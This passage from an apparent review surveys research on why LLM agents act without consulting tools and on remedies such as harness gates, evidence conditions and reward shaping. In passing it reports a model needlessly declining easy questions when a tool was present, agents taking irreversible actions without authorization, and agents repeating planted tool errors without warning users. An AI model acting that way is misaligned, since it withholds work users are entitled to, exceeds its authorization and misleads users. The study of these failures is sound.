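Random variation in the bets probably doesn't explain Pal and colleagues' results, because the direction of each model's bets was about 90% correlated under two payoff rules. Average consistency varied with how they measured belief, from 0.36 with stated confidence to 0.47 with the probability of "yes" and 0.61 with a measure based on repeated answers. They didn't use every measure in every setting, but the differences suggest that at least some of the measured beliefs weren't what the models acted on.

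This objection applies less to results from a single run. The low mismatch rates in Wang's poker study came from comparing decisions and actions within the same response. In the STOCKTAKE business simulation, an agent correctly wrote that a port was blocked and then relied on goods stuck behind it. This is better evidence of a failure to act on a belief. Kingston and colleagues, however, used separate prompts to ask for beliefs and actions in liar's dice, so either explanation could account for their mismatches.

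Another approach is to estimate beliefs from the model's activations at the moment it acts. Okcu and colleagues did this in their grid and split the expected loss from each move into two parts. The dice example with two equally likely odds shows how the split works. Bidding without checking has an expected payoff of −0.206, declining has 0, and learning the odds first has +0.098. For an agent that bids:

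Expected loss = 0.098 − (−0.206) = 0.304

Belief–action gap = 0 − (−0.206) = 0.206

Value of perfect information = 0.098 − 0 = 0.098

The gap is the part of the agent's loss that comes from choosing badly given its beliefs. The rest, the value of information, comes from not knowing more. In the grid, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning seemed to make the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

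These figures also depend on how much the agent valued each position, which Okcu and colleagues had to infer from its moves. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Much of the gap before reasoning could therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) argue in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that it doesn't much matter which belief the model used. If accurate information is present when the model acts, in a form that later parts of the network can easily read, failing to use it is a fault whatever else drove the action.

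Their main evidence comes from a repeated game with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chooses A with a fixed probability. They used probes to estimate this probability from the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, then calculated the best reply to that estimate. This reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, and the best reply to the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the rest.

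This shows that the models played badly given the information available, but not that they represented the opponent's probabilities internally and failed to use them. A simple predictor trained on the visible history of the game estimated those probabilities nearly as well as the probe, perhaps because both amount to counting past moves. The prompt also required the models to answer with a single letter, which left no room to work out the payoffs. Part of the loss was unrelated to beliefs, because the models favored whichever action was labeled A.

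Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the models' beliefs directly. Pushing the activations toward a different opponent strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed their play far more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so stating a belief explicitly was evidently not enough for these models to use it well. The gap between having a belief and using it well was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

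A mismatch between two separately elicited answers therefore supports only the claim that what the agent says is a poor guide to what it will do. If so, a developer can't rely on the agent's stated confidence to decide when it should check. To show that the agent failed to act on a belief, the tester should ask for the belief and the bid in the same run and then change the odds in the prompt. If the stated belief changes and the bid doesn't, the agent probably wasn't using that belief to choose its bid. If both change but the agent still makes bids that lose money by its own stated odds, the fault is more likely in how it turns the odds into a bid.

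## Getting agents to check when it matters

The right remedy depends on why the agent skipped the check. The table gives a remedy to try first for each cause in the previous section:

| Why the agent didn't check | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| It didn't know the tool would help | Rewrite the tool description |
| It was overconfident | Base the decision to check on its measured accuracy, not its stated confidence |
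| It knew it needed the tool and didn't call it | Hold the action until the log contains the call |
| It had already settled on an action | Run the check before it starts to reason about the action |
| It judged the call too expensive | State the real price and stakes, or make the call cheaper |

If the software can predict which odds the agent will need, putting them in the prompt is simpler than any of these.

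### Clearer instructions and tool descriptions

A good tool description covers what the tool returns, when to use it and when not to. For the odds tool, it might read: "Returns the chance that a bid is true, given the number of unseen dice and the matches needed. Use it before any bid whose odds you can't work out exactly." Such a description adds a few dozen tokens to each request and is easy to remove, but the model can ignore it.

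In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B very clear instructions. Each prompt contained a small table with one missing value and stated that missing meant unknown rather than false. The prompt also instructed the model not to assume anything and gave the value's exact location, which the model could look up with a single call. In 33 of 512 responses, the model gave a definite answer without looking up the missing value, which could have changed the answer. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that the value might matter, then treated it as a "no".

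*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness in instructions to check when unsure: agents read optional information only if they know they lack it. Before the agent's first action, the paper's system therefore makes a separate pass that inspects the relevant files and programs with read-only tools and writes the agent a briefing. However, the briefing can mislead the agent. If it quotes a ban on editing an image with other programs but omits the ban's condition, the agent will follow the ban even when it doesn't apply.

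### Blocking an action until the check is in the log

The software around the model, called the harness, can make a check compulsory. In liar's dice, the harness would search the log for an odds call with the right arguments before passing on each proposed bid. If it found none, it would return a message listing the missing odds and let the agent try again. The developer must first define the committing actions, the checks that count for each, and how long a check stays valid, as a tester does before counting blind actions.

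Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a very simple version with agents that answer questions from Wikipedia passages. A search returns short snippets, and the agent has to make another call to read a full passage. Their rule, READ-GATE, rejects an answer if the agent has read nothing, and tells it to read a promising passage first. They ran GPT-5 mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets at its minimal reasoning setting, and on 100 from each at its medium setting:

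| Dataset | Accuracy with minimal reasoning, without and with the rule | Accuracy with medium reasoning, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% → 82.8% | 95% → 95% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% → 69.7% | 90% → 83% |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% → 43.6% | 74% → 70% |

At the minimal setting, the model often answered without reading anything, and forcing it to read raised its accuracy on those questions by 15 to 20 points. Many of the forced reads were unnecessary, though: on HotpotQA, the model had already been right on 58% of the questions it answered without reading.

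At the medium setting, the model usually read without being forced to, so the rule could do little to help. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that reached the step limit rose from 15% to 35%. All eight answers that the rule spoiled came from these runs, so the forced reads had used up steps the agent needed.

A prompt telling the model to read first also reduced the number of answers given without reading, but it didn't match the rule's gain in accuracy. Pasting the top passage into the conversation without a read call changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three datasets. Roh and Han think the model may make better use of a passage it has asked for, though they don't consider this settled.

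The evidence a coding agent needs before an edit depends on the bug, so a general rule like "read something first" is too crude. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a system that writes separate conditions for each bug. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists what the agent should see before each kind of edit and before submitting its work. For example, it may require the agent to look at every function that calls the one it wants to change. An ordinary program links each condition to specific files and functions, drops any it can't verify, and marks the rest as met as the agent views files and runs commands. If the agent proposes an edit before meeting the conditions, the program holds the edit and reports what is missing. After three holds on the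 same target, it lets the edit through and records which conditions were unmet.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests, ECLoop raised the share that GPT-5 mini fixed from 56.2% to 68.0% in a simple harness. MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger model, went from 75.8% to 80.6%. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, GPT-5 mini gained 10.4 points and MiniMax-M2.5 gained 5.0. Token use fell by 1–12%, even counting the call that writes the conditions, apparently because the agents wasted less effort on unsupported edits.

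The blocking itself seems to matter. On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5 mini fixed 68 with the full system but only 58 when ECLoop gave guidance without blocking any edits. It also fixed 58 when a plain-language summary replaced the structured conditions.

ECLoop can confirm that an agent displayed a piece of code, but not that the agent understood it. The model that fixes the bug also writes the conditions, so it may overlook the same thing in both. In the simple harness, each model failed to fix nine bugs with ECLoop that it had fixed without it. Xu and colleagues trace these failures to agents that kept proposing the same edit until the three holds ran out.

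A blocking rule also needs a fallback for when no check can settle the question. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) recommends "investigated non-action", in which the agent gathers what relevant evidence it can, then stops without acting if a necessary condition is still unmet. ECLoop instead allows the action, which is tolerable for a reversible code edit but would be dangerous for a payment.

### Checking only when the missing fact matters

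READ-GATE requires a read before every answer, even when the agent doesn't need one. Bronder tested a more selective rule that requires a read only if the missing information could change the answer. When the model's final answer makes a definite claim, the software tries every possible value for the missing field and calculates the correct answer for each. If those answers differ, the claim lacks support, so the software fetches the real value and has the model answer again. This check doesn't require knowing whether the first answer was right.

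Qwen3-32B obtained the evidence itself in 41 of 64 cases where the missing value mattered, and in 2 it replied that the answer wasn't established. In the other 21 it made unsupported claims; 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The rule added 21 evidence calls. With the evidence, the model corrected all 10 wrong claims and kept all 11 correct ones, so its score rose from 54 to 64 out of 64.

In the later experiment with 512 responses, Bronder replayed each of the 33 unsupported claims from the point where the model had made it. The model withdrew all 33 when the lookup contradicted them and kept all 33 when the lookup supported them. It also kept all 33 when the lookup returned an uninformative reply in the same format, so a second chance to answer would not have been enough to make the model withdraw them.

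These results come from artificial puzzles and one set-up of one model. Another model, Gemma 4, made the call in all 512 responses, so there was nothing for the rule to fix. The rule spoiled none of 11 correct claims, but so few cases are compatible with a true rate as high as 24%, and the later result of zero out of 33 lowers that limit only to 9%. Every correction changed a definite claim to "not established", so the experiments don't show whether evidence would also move the model from "not established" to a definite claim.

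The biggest gap is that Bronder didn't measure needless checks. In 32 control cases, the model already had all the information it needed. In 30 of them, the software deliberately supplied redundant evidence to see whether the model would abandon a correct answer. It didn't, but the rule never had a chance to trigger by mistake. The rule also needs software that can calculate the right answer for every possible value of the missing fact, which is impractical for most real tasks.

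### Gates based on uncertainty

An uncertainty gate estimates the agent's chance of being right without the tool, and requires a check only when the expected gain from checking exceeds the price. Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, the tool is always right, and a call costs 5 cents. The gate should then require a call whenever the agent's chance of being right is below 95%.

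The estimate could come from past accuracy on similar questions or from a probe of the model's activations. Ding and colleagues learn it from training data and give it to the agent, which weighs it against the effort of looking further. This adds little overhead at run time, but an overconfident estimate will lead the agent to act without checking.

Even a good estimate of the agent's accuracy doesn't show what a check would achieve. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents carry out users' requests with tools. At 1,036 decision points, the researchers copied the situation and had the agent take a different kind of step in each copy: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then continued in its usual way until it finished. The researchers scored the 3,115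 outcomes by task success, minus penalties for interaction and for critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorization.

SURE-Act is a small model trained to predict these outcomes and choose the best kind of step. The agent must take that kind of step but fills in the details itself. Once SURE-Act has chosen the same kind of step three times in a row, it stops choosing and the agent completes the task alone.

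Without its rule for stepping back, SURE-Act intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the rule, it intervened at 23% and raised the score by 0.034. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it raised the scores of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B by 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025. After accounting for similarities between tasks, the gains for the 4B and 8B models could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act also reduced interaction cost, though runs became slightly longer.

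SURE-Act's learned choices may not explain its results, because Liu and colleagues couldn't show that it did better than a fixed schedule with about as many interventions. Its training labels were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the trials, the best step changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

More seriously, critical errors increased in every evaluation with detailed results. A developer who mainly wants to prevent blind commitments should penalize those errors more heavily, or block commitments until the agent has authorization.

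### Training that rewards well-chosen calls

Training can change how the agent itself behaves, so that outside software doesn't have to intervene. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and behavior that earns more reward becomes more likely. The result depends heavily on what the reward measures.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can lead it to make too many tool calls or too few. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that under such a reward, needless calls don't lower the model's score as long as the answer is right. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained this way on image tasks hardly used its tools.

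Rewarding calls without penalizing extra ones can be worse. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent trained this way made 18.33 calls per question, when the questions needed an average of 3.15. It used up its budget without answering in 97% of runs. Adding a penalty for extra calls brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

*Spurious Tool Use* has a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and penalizes the unnecessary ones. It deliberately gives no reward for necessary calls, so an agent that skips them loses reward only when its answer is wrong. *ToolVision* (2026) deals with skipped calls more directly. It runs the model sixteen times without tools on each question to measure how much the model needs them, then rewards calls only where tools help and penalizes excessive use. This measurement takes a lot of compute, and a developer may have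 to repeat it as the model improves.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents ToolPoker, a method for training a model to use a poker solver. A single call returns the solver's recommended action and supporting figures, such as the hand's chance of winning. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and about 5,000 poker decisions with written reasoning. A program added solver calls and results to these examples, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for choosing the solver's action, using the right format and running the tool successfully.

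They then had it play 100 games against each of four conventional poker programs:

| Model | Average chips won in Leduc poker | Average chips won in Limit Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Trained with the solver's help, but unable to call it during play | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| ToolPoker | +6.8 | +45.0 |

ToolPoker lost 3 chips in Leduc and 5 in Hold'em against the programs that play closest to equilibrium. Lin and colleagues blame occasional mistakes in calling the solver, but losses that small over 100 games could also be bad luck.

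ToolPoker shows that a small model can learn to call a solver and follow its advice. It doesn't show that the model learned when a call was worthwhile, because the reward didn't penalize needless calls. The training also always treated the solver's action as correct, so the model had no practice at rejecting a bad result.

### When a remedy causes the opposite error

Adding a tool can make a model worse at questions that don't need it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. The models got 98.2% right with no tool, but 63.5% when they had a related tool that couldn't help, such as a lookup for population figures.

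Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% without a tool to 23.4% with one available, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. The rate of needless calls would therefore not capture most of this failure. For example, the model could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. The effect varied widely across models, and Grok 4.1 Fast got every question right with the tool available.

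Paturi and colleagues then told the models that tools were optional and that the tools didn't limit what they could answer. This raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. But on questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS-20B's tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4% and its accuracy from 84.6% to 79.8%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the same questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so a developer has to test the wording on each model.

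Agents can also keep checking after they have recognized that it's pointless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight actions to answer a question using a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated paragraphs. When the tool failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions at that point, but got 114 right when forced to answer.

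Written instructions didn't solve this problem. At best, the models partly followed a stated stopping rule. When the prompt stated their budget, the smaller models mostly answered on their last action. Doubling the budget roughly doubled their calls to a failing source without improving their success.

The effective remedy was a harness rule that allowed only a final answer after five useless results in a row. Average success across working, failing and recovering sources rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five models. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

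The limit of five failed searches suited sources that recovered after at most three failures, but it would stop an agent too soon if recovery took longer. An answer from memory after five failed searches is still a guess. The test counted a missing answer as wrong, so guessing could not lower the agent's score. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the harness should also let the agent decline to answer.

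A relevant tool result may still be wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered tool results to contain plausible errors. On average, 14 models adopted the error from 68.0% of corrupted web searches, 40.1% of document summaries by another model, and 35.5% of calculations. Some of this is reasonable, since a search engine often has newer information than the model, but the models also adopted the error from 56.4% of corrupted searches on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an error from a search or calculation included a warning to the user. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the search errors.

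Yang and colleagues tried three instructions with six of the models, which adopted search errors more often than the full group:

| Added instruction | Search errors adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Calculation errors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
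| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

The verification instruction offers the best balance because it led the models to repeat fewer search errors without reducing their accuracy when the search results were correct. The models still repeated 70% of the errors. Searching again may not have helped much, because the researchers planted the same wrong answer for a given question each time. An independent source would be a better check.

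Requiring an agent to check its answers with a tool can make it less accurate if it trusts the tool too much. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time from memory and the tool is right 90% of the time. The agent always accepts a correct result, and a wrong result replaces its correct answer 56% of the time. The check then fixes 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of all answers and spoils 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.56 = 5.3%, so the agent does slightly better without it.

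### A before-and-after test

A remedy can remove every blind action and still make the agent worse overall, so the tester should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and report the blind-action rate, needless-call rate, decision quality and cost together. These must not be tasks used to write the instructions, set a threshold or train the model. All variants of a task should go in the same set, either development or test, as Liu and colleagues arranged for SURE-Act. The test set should also include decisions that require no check and some where the tool fails.

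If the remedy involves training, the model may need the tool less often afterward, so the tester should measure that need again. It also helps to run the unmodified agent twice, as Liu and colleagues did. Any difference between those two runs is noise, and a remedy has to produce a clearly larger change to count as effective.

Consider again the invented agent that makes 400 bids, 250 of which need a check. It checks 100 of those and also makes 30 needless calls. Suppose a check raises the expected payoff by 10 cents on a bid that needs one and by nothing on the others, and each call costs 6 cents. The developer tries a rule that forces a call before every bid, and then a selective gate that requires calls on 225 of the bids that need them and 30 that don't:

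| | Before | Forced check | Selective gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-action rate | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Needless-call rate | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Expected winnings before call costs | $40.00 | $55.00 | $52.50 |
| Cost of calls | $7.80 | $24.00 | $15.30 |
| Expected winnings after call costs | $32.20 | $31.00 | $37.20 |

The forced check eliminates blind actions and produces the best bids, but it earns $1.20 less than the original agent because its 270 extra calls cost $16.20 and the 150 useful ones gain only $15.00. The selective gate leaves 25 blind actions but earns $5.00 more than the original agent.

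The ranking depends on the stakes. If the stakes were ten times as high and calls still cost 6 cents, the forced check would gain $150.00 for the same $16.20. It would then beat the selective gate, because each missed check would cost a dollar.

The tester should calculate winnings from the true odds of each bid, because using actual wins and losses would add a lot of random variation. Even then, 400 bids are too few to compare the versions on winnings. If the difference in payoff per bid has a standard deviation of 30 cents, distinguishing the selective gate's gain from zero would take about 2,200 independent bids, and distinguishing the forced check's loss from zero would take about 38,000.
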